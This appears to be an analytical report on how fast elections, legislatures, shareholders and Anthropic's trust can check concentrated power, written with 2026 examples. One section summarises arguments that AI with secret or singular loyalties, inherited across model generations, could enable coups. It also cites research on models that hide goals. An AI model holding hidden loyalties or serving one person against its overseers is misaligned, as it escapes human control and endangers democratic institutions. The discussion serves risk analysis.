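An elected government can also weaken the checks on its power one law at a time. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in April 2010, enough to replace the constitution, and the new one came into force on 1 January 2012. Fidesz also rewrote the electoral law and filled the courts and other oversight bodies with its allies, while much of the press passed to owners friendly to the party. It won again in 2014, 2018 and 2022. The European Parliament declared in 2022 that Hungary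 had become an "electoral autocracy", a state that holds elections without being a full democracy.

On 12 April 2026 Hungarians voted Fidesz out. The Tisza party, led by Péter Magyar, won 141 of the 199 seats and Orbán's alliance won 52, on a turnout of 79%. Orbán had governed for 16 years, and an election could still remove him. Tisza's victory was large enough to let it amend the constitution, which takes two-thirds of the seats. It won that majority with about 53% of the party vote, under an electoral system that rewards the largest party. Fidesz had won two-thirds of the seats with 54% in 2022.

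One recovery does not show that elections can always reverse this kind of erosion. Hugo Chávez first took office as president of Venezuela in 1999. In July 2024 the electoral authority declared his successor, Nicolás Maduro, re-elected, although the opposition published tally sheets showing that he had lost heavily, and Maduro began another term in January 2025. Nobody can say exactly when between 1999 and 2024 Venezuelans lost the power to vote out their government, and Hungarians could not have known before April 2026 whether they still had that power. When power is seized slowly, elections are useful partly because they test whether voters can still remove the government.

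### The argument that AI could replace the people

Each of these leaders needed soldiers, police officers, judges or members of parliament to go along with him. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this need. The paper considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Such AI could also control robots that replace human soldiers and workers.

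One of the three risk factors they describe is AI systems with a singular loyalty, meaning they openly obey one leader. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military AI follow presidential orders, and the designers might never decide what it should do when an order is illegal. Human soldiers can refuse such an order, as some did in Seoul, but a system built this way would carry it out.

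AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an army or ministry while working for someone else, most likely an executive of the company that made them. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, one generation could pass the loyalty to the next without any employee knowing. The third risk factor is exclusive access to powerful AI. A few executives or officials might have much stronger systems than anyone else, because few organisations can afford to build them and the developers may withhold the most dangerous abilities from the public.

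Each of these makes the others more likely. An executive whose AI researchers obey only him could order them to build secret loyalties into the next model. A president with the best AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army.

Forethought distinguishes coups that use military AI from conventional coups and democratic erosion that AI makes easier. These would probably take very different amounts of time. If machines that obey one person make up a large part of an army, the decisive step could take hours or less, because no officers would have to guess what the others will do. Preparation would take longer, since someone must first build those machines and persuade the army to rely on them. A company that secretly built its own force would also need factories. Forethought expects AI to speed up this work greatly, with one project contributing more to military research in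 months than the rest of the world does in a decade.

A gradual seizure of power would resemble Hungary's. A head of state could use AI to plan election campaigns, enforce laws selectively against opponents and replace civil servants who might refuse or report illegal orders. The process would probably take years because the leader would still have to win votes and pass laws, but each step would require fewer willing officials than it would without AI.

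### Which parts of the argument are strong

The best-supported premise is that power grabs have depended on cooperation. Singh's account of coups, Fujimori's success and Yoon's failure all fit it. But the need for cooperation has often failed to prevent power grabs. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and in each of them enough people went along. AI would therefore remove a safeguard that is already unreliable in many countries, though it has been strong in mature democracies, where coups are rare.

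The claim about capabilities is much weaker as a description of the present. Forethought says that all three risk factors depend on AI far more advanced than the systems of 2025. Capability has grown quickly since then, but OpenAI's agents still fail at much of the company's research work. Forethought also acknowledges that robots need further advances before they could replace soldiers at most tasks. Much of its case is therefore a forecast, and anyone who expects progress to stall before AI becomes that advanced can reject the conclusion without disputing the history.

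Secret loyalties have some experimental support, since researchers have trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it. But these deceptions were simple and easy to discover, and secretly adding one to a prominent model would have been very difficult in 2025. Whether it becomes easier depends on whether methods of hiding loyalties improve faster than methods of finding them, and the authors do not claim to know which will. They worry more that outside auditors will have weaker AI than the company they are checking, or too little access to its models.

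Companies already have some exclusive access, because they can use new models for months before the public hears of them. This gives a company's leaders a temporary advantage, but not control over a state. Rival companies with similar models could also use them to detect a plot to seize power or defend against it. Forethought accepts that a single dominant project would be considerably more dangerous than several, but still sees a serious risk with several.

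Critics who expect slow adoption, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, have their strongest case in the armed forces, because an army has extra reasons for caution about machines that might turn on it. Davidson and his co-authors reply that military competition, or a war, would push governments to deploy such systems before testing them properly. Both could be right, because adoption could be slow for years and then speed up in a crisis, when outsiders are least able to scrutinise it.

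Another objection, which the paper partly turns into a proposal, is that a machine that replaces a soldier need not be more obedient. Developers could train military AI to refuse illegal orders, and it might do so more consistently than frightened conscripts. The decision to refuse would then be made during the months or years in which developers write and test the system's rules, rather than on the night of the coup. In Seoul, thousands of people could still change their minds after the declaration, whereas with automated forces a few designers and officials would have settled most of the matter in advance, perhaps without thinking about a coup.

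### How long the window might be

The windows below start at the first open step toward seizing power. The estimates for AI are guesses based on the mechanisms described above, because nobody has carried out a coup using AI.

| Route | Plausible window | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coup with automated forces | Minutes to days | Plotters have few people to persuade, though soldiers outside their control may resist |
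| Military coup | Hours to about a week | Soldiers quickly settle on the side they expect to win |
| Self-coup | Hours to a few days | The leader already commands the army, so the outcome depends on whether people obey |
| Secret build-up of a private force | Weeks to months after discovery | Factories and robots take time to expand, and the state may still be stronger |
| Takeover through emergency laws | Two to eighteen months | The leader needs votes in parliament and the consent of other officeholders |
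| Erosion with AI assistance | One to several years | Elections and courts still set the pace, but the leader needs fewer officials |
| Erosion without AI | Several years to decades | The government changes laws and replaces judges and officials gradually |

The shortest estimates of how long it would take to seize power are the least certain. A takeover within minutes would be realistic only if machines had already replaced most of the people who could resist. It would take far longer if the army had automated only a tenth of its forces. Whoever seized power would also have to govern. A coup that captured the capital in an hour could still fail within weeks if workers and officials in the rest of the country refused to cooperate, unless AI had replaced them too.

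In South Korea, senior officers and ministers knew of the preparations months ahead. A plot that relied on AI models with secret loyalties might be known only to the people who trained them, and as AI takes over the training, fewer people would be able to warn anyone.

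## Elections, early removal and the time from votes to laws

Voters usually restrain powerful people only through the officeholders they elect, who decide later whether to act against a company or a president, as in South Korea in December 2024. An election's response time therefore includes both the wait for polling day and the months after the count.

### From a public worry to a binding law

A new issue has to reach voters early enough for them to find a candidate who cares about it. American parties choose most of their candidates in primary elections, which have early filing deadlines. In Texas, anyone who wanted a party's nomination for the election of 3 November 2026 had to file by 8 December 2025. An AI scandal in the summer of 2026 would have come too late to bring new challengers into those races.

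Politicians who are already running can change position much faster. In 2025 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he promised to stop issuing permits for data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, count him among several Republicans who abruptly switched as public anger grew. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some permits. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised a moratorium on new data centres.

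Members of the new Congress take office on 3 January 2027, 61 days after the election, and the president elected on 7 November 2028 will take office 74 days later. A bill then has to pass both chambers, and most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill.

The Take It Down Act shows how long a law can take to come into force even when almost everyone agrees on it. The act requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. Senators introduced it in January 2025, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. Platforms then had a year to set up a removal procedure, so the duty to remove images came into force 16 months after the bill's introduction. Congress can move faster in a crisis, at least when the president wants the law. After the investment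 bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, Congress took 18 days to approve a $700 billion bank rescue that President Bush had requested, although the House rejected the first version.

British voters may wait longer for an election, but the winners can take office and pass laws sooner afterwards. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called an election on 22 May 2024, Labour won it on 4 July, and Keir Starmer replaced him the next day. A British government with a majority controls most of the House of Commons' timetable, and the unelected upper house can delay most bills by only about a year. Ministers recalled Parliament on Saturday 12 April 2025 because they feared that the Chinese owner of British Steel would let its blast furnaces go cold. Parliament passed a law that day letting ministers direct the company.

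A law of that kind could restrain an AI developer just as quickly if ministers wanted it. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful AI models, but a year after Labour won the election, the government had not introduced a bill.

| Step | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Longest wait for a national election | Two years for the House, four for the president | About five years |
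| Deadline for candidates | Varies by state; almost 11 months before the vote in Texas | 19 working days before the vote |
| From election to taking office | 61 days for Congress, 74 for the president | Usually one day for a prime minister |
| An ordinary law | 16 months until it bound companies (Take It Down Act) | 14 months to final approval, with many parts taking effect later (Employment Rights Act 2025) |
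| A law in an emergency | 18 days (bank rescue, 2008) | One day (steel, 2025) |

### Removing officeholders early

Several procedures can remove an officeholder before the next scheduled election. In a vote of no confidence, a parliament declares that it no longer supports the government. Impeachment is a formal charge by a legislature, usually followed by a trial. In a recall, voters remove an official before their term ends.

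| Route | Who can start it | Legal minimum | A real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence with a named successor (Spain) | A tenth of the lower house | Five days between motion and vote | 2018: Socialists file a motion on 25 May, and the lower house removes Mariano Rajoy on 1 June |
| No confidence, then an election (UK) | Members of parliament | Now 25 working days between dissolution and election | 1979: James Callaghan loses by one vote on 28 March, and Britain votes on 3 May |
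| Snap election (UK) | The prime minister | The same 25 working days | 2024: Sunak calls an election on 22 May, and Britain votes on 4 July |
| Impeachment (US president) | A majority of the House | None | 2021: the House impeaches Trump seven days after the attack on the Capitol, and the Senate acquits him 31 days later |
| Recall (Piqua, Ohio) | Residents, by petition | 40 days between petition and vote | 2026: residents file on 10 September and remove three commissioners on 3 November |

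Only the recall in Piqua began with voters. The other routes require members of parliament, a prime minister or the House of Representatives to act first. British voters can recall a member of parliament, but only after certain criminal convictions or after the House of Commons suspends the member for at least ten sitting days. Americans cannot recall a president or a member of Congress, and no one can call a US national election early.

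Removing a leader quickly does not always produce a new government quickly. Spain's no-confidence motion names the next prime minister, so Pedro Sánchez took office the day after Rajoy lost the vote. In Germany, Chancellor Olaf Scholz's coalition collapsed on 6 November 2024. He deliberately lost a confidence vote in December to bring about an election, which was held on 23 February 2025. His successor took office on 6 May, six months after the collapse.

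An American president keeps all his powers during an impeachment trial, whereas South Korea's president lost his as soon as the Assembly impeached him. Conviction takes two-thirds of the senators present, and the Senate has never convicted a president. In 2021 it voted 57 to 43 to convict Trump, ten votes short, after he had left office. CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992* notes that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat in line to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a third impeachment. A conviction would make Vice President JD Vance president but would not change any rule on AI.

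Recall is possible only where local law provides for it, and fewer than half of US states let voters recall a governor. Californians removed Governor Gray Davis on 7 October 2003, 76 days after officials certified the petition. Under the City of Piqua's charter, organisers have 30 days to collect 1,250 signatures, and the vote must be held 40 to 60 days after they file (WYSO, *Piqua special recall election has its roots in a data center dispute*, 2026).

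Recall is much slower in Union, another Ohio city, where residents want to remove three council members over a data centre. The city's charter allows a recall only at the next municipal primary or general election. WHIO-TV's *Citizens working to recall city officials over Montgomery County data center* (2026) reported in December that this means November 2027, when the three are up for re-election anyway. In Sidney, residents first had to petition to create a recall procedure. A city official refused to forward their petition, and the Ohio Supreme Court ordered the city to do so, according to Court News Ohio's *Sidney Must Submit City Recall Election Proposal to Board of Elections* (2026).

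Piqua's voters also removed their commissioners about a year after the decision that caused the recall. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reported that the commissioners had approved a data centre for Meta in November 2025. On the day of the recall, voters also banned large data centres. WHIO-TV's *Changes coming to Piqua after elections* (2026) reported that city officials could not say whether the ban affected Meta's project, which was already under way. The city then cancelled its commission meetings for two weeks because it had too few sworn-in commissioners.

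### The midterm elections of November 2026

The 2026 elections were the first national test in the United States of whether anger about AI could change how people voted. Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from Republicans. By 4 December they had won 260 of the 435 House seats, with two races undecided. Lee (2026), in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, dates the last majority that large to 1990. Democrats will also hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats.

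In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. Two-thirds expected AI to do society more harm than good. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports a similar pattern in CBS's own poll, where most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, doubts that AI decided many votes. In an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, less than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue, and Gallup's respondents ranked them tenth of eleven. These results are compatible with the exit polls, because a voter can call several issues major factors but only one the most important. According to *North Carolina win gives Democrats biggest US House majority since early 1990s* (2026),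 the main causes of the Democrats' win were frustration with the economy and with a war against Iran that had raised petrol prices. Democrats would probably have won without AI as an issue, though perhaps by less. Voters who cared about AI leaned towards them, but some may have cared because their party's candidates kept talking about it.

It is also hard to tell what these voters wanted. The NBC question combined AI with data centres, and many people who disliked data centres were worried about electricity bills, noise and water. Someone can vote against a nearby data centre without having a view on how companies should test new models. Other polls point to broader concern, including an October Reuters poll in which most voters wanted new federal rules on AI.

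AI companies and their investors funded campaigns for both stricter and lighter AI regulation. Public First, which supports stricter regulation and received money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, spent at least $54 million. Its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. The two groups fought hardest over a New York congressional primary in June, which Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, lost. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him.

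Outspending an opponent did not guarantee victory in November either. Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, but Democrats won nearly all the statewide races there (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). The larger concern for accountability is that voters heard about AI policy partly through ads funded by people whose companies that policy would restrain.

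### What the new Congress could pass

Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules and will remain president until January 2029 unless he leaves office early. Democrats can pass a bill in the House without any Republican votes, but they need Republican votes at every later step. The table applies if all members vote and Democrats stay united.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
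|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The two undecided House races could reduce the 30 to 28. No party has held more than 290 House seats since the late 1970s, so in practice an override needs support from both parties. Congress overrode Trump once in his first term, when he vetoed the annual defence bill on 23 December 2020 and both chambers had voted to override him by 1 January. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, suggests that Democrats could put AI rules into bills that, like the defence bill, Congress has to pass every year, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). In the closing weeks of the old Congress, members of both parties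 were trying this with restrictions on AI chip exports to China.

Some Republicans are willing to vote for related measures. On 9 November the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. That is more than two-thirds, but the vote was procedural and the bill had something for both parties, so the result is weak evidence of support for rules on AI models themselves.

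Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of the bills, describes proposals that go much further:

- The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would require incident reports and independent audits. The commerce secretary could also suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".
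- The AI Kill Switch Act, which the Democrat Ted Lieu plans to push, would require companies to keep a means of shutting down their systems. The secretary of homeland security could order them to use it after certain catastrophic incidents.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and the Democrat Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a federal agency to oversee it.

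The first two would matter most in a sudden emergency because, once enacted, they would let an official stop a model without waiting for Congress. But that official would serve a president who opposes mandatory rules, and might never use the power.

Any bill that the old Congress has not passed lapses on 3 January, and its sponsors have to start again. Sanders plans to do so in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte. That would strengthen the bill but could lose it the Republican votes it needs.

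In early December, WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* found no consensus among Democrats on which ideas should go into a final AI law, or on whether federal rules should replace those of the states. To protect their own committees' authority, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI. AI must also compete for time with the party's 100-day agenda, which centres on living costs and investigations of the Trump administration, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026).

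Investigations can start before any of this is resolved. In October, senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies to describe their security practices and any unintended actions by their AI tools. They were in the minority and could not compel answers, but from January they will lead the committees and can subpoena executives to testify under oath. Neither the president nor Senate Republicans can veto a subpoena. Subpoenas cannot stop a company from training a model, but they could reduce the months in which outsiders know nothing about it.

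### Quicker votes in towns and states

Without waiting for Congress, local voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November, according to Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development*. Other counts differ slightly because they include different measures. Voters approved five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, among other restrictions, and rejected 13 measures that favoured data centres.

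Residents of two Ohio communities got to vote on data centres because judges acted within weeks. In Trenton, residents filed a petition for a ban in July. The city council refused in August to put it on the ballot, and the Ohio Supreme Court unanimously overruled the council, as WYSU's *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters* (2026) reported. The ban passed in November, four months after the petition, with 80% of the vote. Officials in the village of Ashville tried to keep a data centre deal from voters by arguing that they had approved it as emergency legislation. The court rejected that argument, and 82% of voters then opposed the deal.

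Local councils had often been faster still. Ohio had 125 local moratoriums on data centres before polling day (Rogelberg, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*, 2026). A statewide ban on big data centres has been much harder to achieve. Organisers needed more than 413,000 valid signatures from half of Ohio's counties, and in April they had about three months to collect them (WYSU, *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle*, 2026). They now hope to reach the 2027 ballot.

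The new bans mostly affect future data centres. According to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), projects that already have permits or are under construction are likely to go ahead largely as planned. Trenton's ban came too late to stop the data centre already under construction there. Developers can also go to court, as one did in Urbana after the council paused construction for a year. A company that cannot build in one town can try another town or another country. The bans may raise the cost of computing power over time, but they don't restrict what companies train on the machines they already have.

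Rules on AI models themselves have come from state legislatures. The table gives dates for three well-known laws, all of which began before the 2026 campaign.

| Law | Introduced | Signed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act | April 2024 | May 2024 | February 2026 as first planned; legislators later postponed it |
| California's SB 53, on frontier AI | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
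| New York's RAISE Act, on frontier AI | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 |

Colorado's legislators passed their AI law in about a month and then gave companies almost two years to prepare. California took eight months to pass SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but the law took effect three months later. Legislators choose how long to wait before a law takes effect, and companies usually lobby for a long delay.

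More states may now pass such laws. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and took full control of six more state governments. Two of the people behind earlier state laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, are moving to Congress. But some states also have long waits between legislative sessions. The Texas legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, for at most 140 days. If Hinojosa needs a new law for her moratorium and the legislature doesn't pass it in the session that starts in January, the next regular session is in 2029.

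### How soon the vote could bind an AI company

Supporters of AI regulation see 2026 as proof that voters can respond quickly, which is convincing where the officials voters can reach control something a company needs, such as permission to build. Democrats had taken up data centres as a campaign issue only about a year before the election, and by polling day a Republican governor had reversed his position and dozens of towns had voted for restrictions. The case is much weaker for decisions made inside an AI company, since a town cannot tell OpenAI or Anthropic when to train a model or how to test it.

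Those companies are already subject to SB 53, but lawmakers Californians elected in 2022 and 2024 passed it. The sceptical reading is more accurate for new federal rules. A bill introduced in January 2027 that moved as fast as the Take It Down Act would bind companies in about May 2028, 18 months after the election. By then, METR's time horizon would have doubled four or five times if it kept doubling every four months. If Trump vetoed the bill and Congress could not override him, supporters would have to wait until January 2029 for a new president, who might not sign it either. At that rate, the horizon would have grown about a hundredfold by then.

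A crisis could shorten these delays. Mills thinks one could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, and the 2008 bank rescue shows that frightened legislators can act quickly. But legislators saw Lehman fail the day it happened, while the public waited about 13 months for an independent estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. Legislators in a hurry can also write bad law. If a capability jump begins in 2027, the Congress elected in November 2026 will have to respond. Passing a new law against the president's wishes will take at least 11 Republican senators, and no regular Senate election will take place before November 2028.

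## Shareholder votes and company boards

Shareholders and directors already have the legal power to restrain an AI company, without waiting for a new law. Shareholders usually vote only at the annual meeting, while directors can meet at a day's notice. But at several leading AI companies, the founders or a special body hold the deciding votes.

### From a proposal to a vote

In 2023 the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, wanted Apple to report on how it used AI and to publish any ethical guidelines it followed. It relied on Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of listed companies, which requires a company to include a qualifying shareholder's proposal in its proxy statement, the document that lets shareholders vote without attending the meeting. Shareholders qualify if they have held at least $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000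 for two or $25,000 for one. The proposal can be at most 500 words.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 September 2023 | Last day for Apple to receive proposals, 120 days before the anniversary of its previous proxy statement |
| Autumn 2023 | Apple asks the SEC's staff to agree that it may leave the proposal out |
| 3 January 2024 | The staff refuse |
| 11 January 2024 | Apple publishes its proxy statement and recommends a vote against the proposal |
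| 28 February 2024 | Shareholders vote at the annual meeting, and 37.5% support the proposal |

The deadline for shareholder proposals fell 167 days before the vote. Most large companies have a similar gap, because they usually send out the proxy statement six or seven weeks before the annual meeting. With a lead time of 5.5 months, an issue that arises on a random day waits 5.5 to 17.5 months for a vote, or 11.5 months on average. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow about sevenfold in 11.5 months.

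Even a majority could not have forced Apple to publish the report. State law gives directors the job of managing a company, and the SEC's rule lets a company leave out a proposal on a matter that shareholders cannot decide under state law. Shareholders therefore usually word their proposals as requests. They can adopt binding bylaws on matters such as how the company elects its directors, but Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, limits this power. Its Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that a bylaw cannot force directors to spend money when their duties to the company might require them to refuse.

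A request can still have an effect. Some companies agree to part of it before the meeting if the shareholder withdraws the proposal, and such a deal may take only weeks. Directors who ignore a majority vote risk losing shareholders' support, but not until the next annual meeting.

### The SEC's changes in 2025 and 2026

The SEC has made it easier for companies to leave shareholder proposals off the ballot. In February 2025 its staff announced that they would judge an issue by its significance to the particular company and would no longer consider its importance to society. Companies had long complained that people with tiny stakes were using the ballot for political causes, and support for social and environmental proposals had fallen for several years.

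In November 2025 the SEC staff stopped reviewing most company requests to exclude shareholder proposals for the season ending 30 September 2026, citing the backlog after a government shutdown and the large amount of guidance they had already published. A company still had to give notice at least 80 days before filing its proxy statement. If it also stated that it had a reasonable basis for leaving a proposal out, the staff would send a letter saying they did not object.

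The Apple proposal reached the ballot only after the staff refused Apple's request to exclude it. Under the 2025 policy, Apple could have left it out, and the AFL-CIO would have had less than three months to persuade a court to intervene.

The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had gone further in a speech in October 2025, arguing that Delaware law might not give shareholders any right to put non-binding proposals to a vote. If courts agreed, companies incorporated in Delaware could refuse nearly all the proposals that shareholders now submit. In January 2026 the SEC's staff also stopped investors with less than $5 million of a company's stock from using the agency's public filing system to campaign for votes. A wider rewrite of the shareholder proposal rule was on the commission's agenda for 2026, so the deadlines and ownership thresholds may change again.

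### What founders' extra votes do to the result

AI proposals have attracted substantial support at companies without a controlling founder. In June 2024, 43% of the votes at Netflix backed a request similar to the one at Apple. At Microsoft that December, about 36% supported a report on how the company obtained its AI training data. Both proposals were requests for disclosure, so the results are weak evidence of how investors would vote on a request to slow down or stop training a model.

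In 2024, shareholder proposals for reports on AI-generated misinformation each received less than a fifth of the vote at Alphabet and Meta. The proposals' wording may explain part of the low support, but so do the companies' voting rights. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's shares but controls about 61% of its votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Elon Musk likewise controls SpaceX, which makes the Grok models and went public in June 2026.

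If founders hold a fraction f of the votes and oppose a proposal, and a fraction s of the other votes support it, the result is

R = (1 − f) × s

The table applies this to four companies and assumes that everyone votes.

| Company | Founders' share of the votes | Result if half of the others support a proposal | Result if all of the others do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Very small | About 50% | Almost 100% |
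| Alphabet | Slightly over half | About 24% | About 49% |
| Meta | About 61% | About 20% | About 39% |
| Anthropic | About 61% | About 19% | About 39% |

A result of 17% in favour at Meta would mean that about 44% of outside investors' votes were in favour. Directors can work out this figure to see what outside investors think, but nothing obliges them to act on it.

### Acting between annual meetings

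Investors can also try to replace the directors. In a proxy contest, they nominate their own candidates and ask other shareholders to vote for them. They can sometimes call a special meeting, or make a decision without one by collecting enough signatures, which is called written consent. The table gives the rules for a Delaware company, with a board meeting for comparison.

| Route | Notice | Main obstacle |
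|---|---|---|
| Proxy contest at the annual meeting | Company bylaws usually require nominations 90 to 120 days before the anniversary of the last meeting | The challengers have to ask holders of at least 67% of the votes for support |
| Special meeting | 10 to 60 days | Only the board can call one unless the company's charter or bylaws allow others to, and they often require 10% to 25% of the shares |
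| Written consent | None, but the signatures have to arrive within 60 days | Many listed companies forbid it in their charters |
| Board meeting | Set by the bylaws, often 24 hours | Directors decide, and shareholders have no vote |

Investors with few shares can win board seats, but it takes months. Engine No. 1, an investment fund that owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, announced its campaign for new directors on 7 December 2020. On 26 May 2021, shareholders elected three of its candidates to the 12-member board. The fund succeeded because the largest asset managers, which vote for millions of savers, supported some of its candidates.

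A shareholder who controls the votes can act in a day. On 16 June 2016 National Amusements, the Redstone family's holding company, which held about 80% of the votes in the media company Viacom, used written consent to remove five of its directors. The directors went to court, and the two sides settled in August. A founder with a majority of the votes could replace directors as quickly if the charter allowed it, so the fastest shareholder procedures mostly help the people outsiders would want to check.

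### Who has the votes at Anthropic

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
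|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | None unless the law requires it | Yes |

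The founders' company has a single Class F share, and each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Each founder also owns ordinary shares with about 1.6% of the total votes (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). If all seven voted together, they would have about 61%.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that issuing more stock does not reduce the founders' 50.1% of the votes. If most of the founders cannot agree, those votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. This is the main situation in which public investors could decide an outcome. Anthropic warned buyers that they would generally be unable to affect any result "regardless of how they vote".

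Some of Anthropic's largest investors have no general vote. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, both in Class N shares, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. They have more influence as suppliers, because their contracts govern matters such as when Anthropic can draw on financing. Zinner adds that these rights alone do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

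Public investors will also have to wait to submit proposals. Under the present holding periods, someone who bought shares on the first day cannot qualify until November 2027, although employees and earlier investors might qualify sooner. The 2027 annual meeting will probably be over by then, so the first-day buyer's proposal could not reach a vote before 2028, and the founders could then vote it down by themselves.

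Public investors can also sue in some cases. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit with the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Delaware lets shareholders of a listed company of this type sue over that duty if together they own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. But judges give directors wide discretion, and people harmed by the company cannot sue under this provision unless they own shares.

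### How much the trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the part of Anthropic's structure designed to check the company. It has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. The four at the time of the listing were:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who heads the think tank Center for a New American Security
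- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

A trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the general shareholder vote, which the founders control, elects the other three. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They also cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves, and would have to elect directors willing to do so.

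The trust's power is least certain over its fourth board seat. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust chooses three directors alone. It nominates the fourth, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, has to agree before that person can join or leave the board. Zinner also reports that one of the trust's seats requires extra approval. If the committee refused, the trust could count on only three of seven votes, one short of a majority.

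The trust has already lost its board majority once because of a vacancy. Jay Kreps, one of the directors it had chosen, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post about the company before its listing. For more than four months, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. This was an ordinary vacancy, and the trustees might act faster in an emergency, but they left the seat empty while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

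Under the charter that loops examined, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trust would therefore have no detection lag for those actions and could ask its directors to intervene. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. According to loops, it would do so through its directors.

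Critics doubt that the trust could win a serious dispute. Before the listing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it on terms that Anthropic had not published. Loops found no such power in the charter and inferred that it must be in the trust's own agreement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the new arrangement as letting the founders overrule the trust with the employees' support. If he is right, the trust can check the founders only while employees do not side with them, and most employees have a financial interest in the company's growth.

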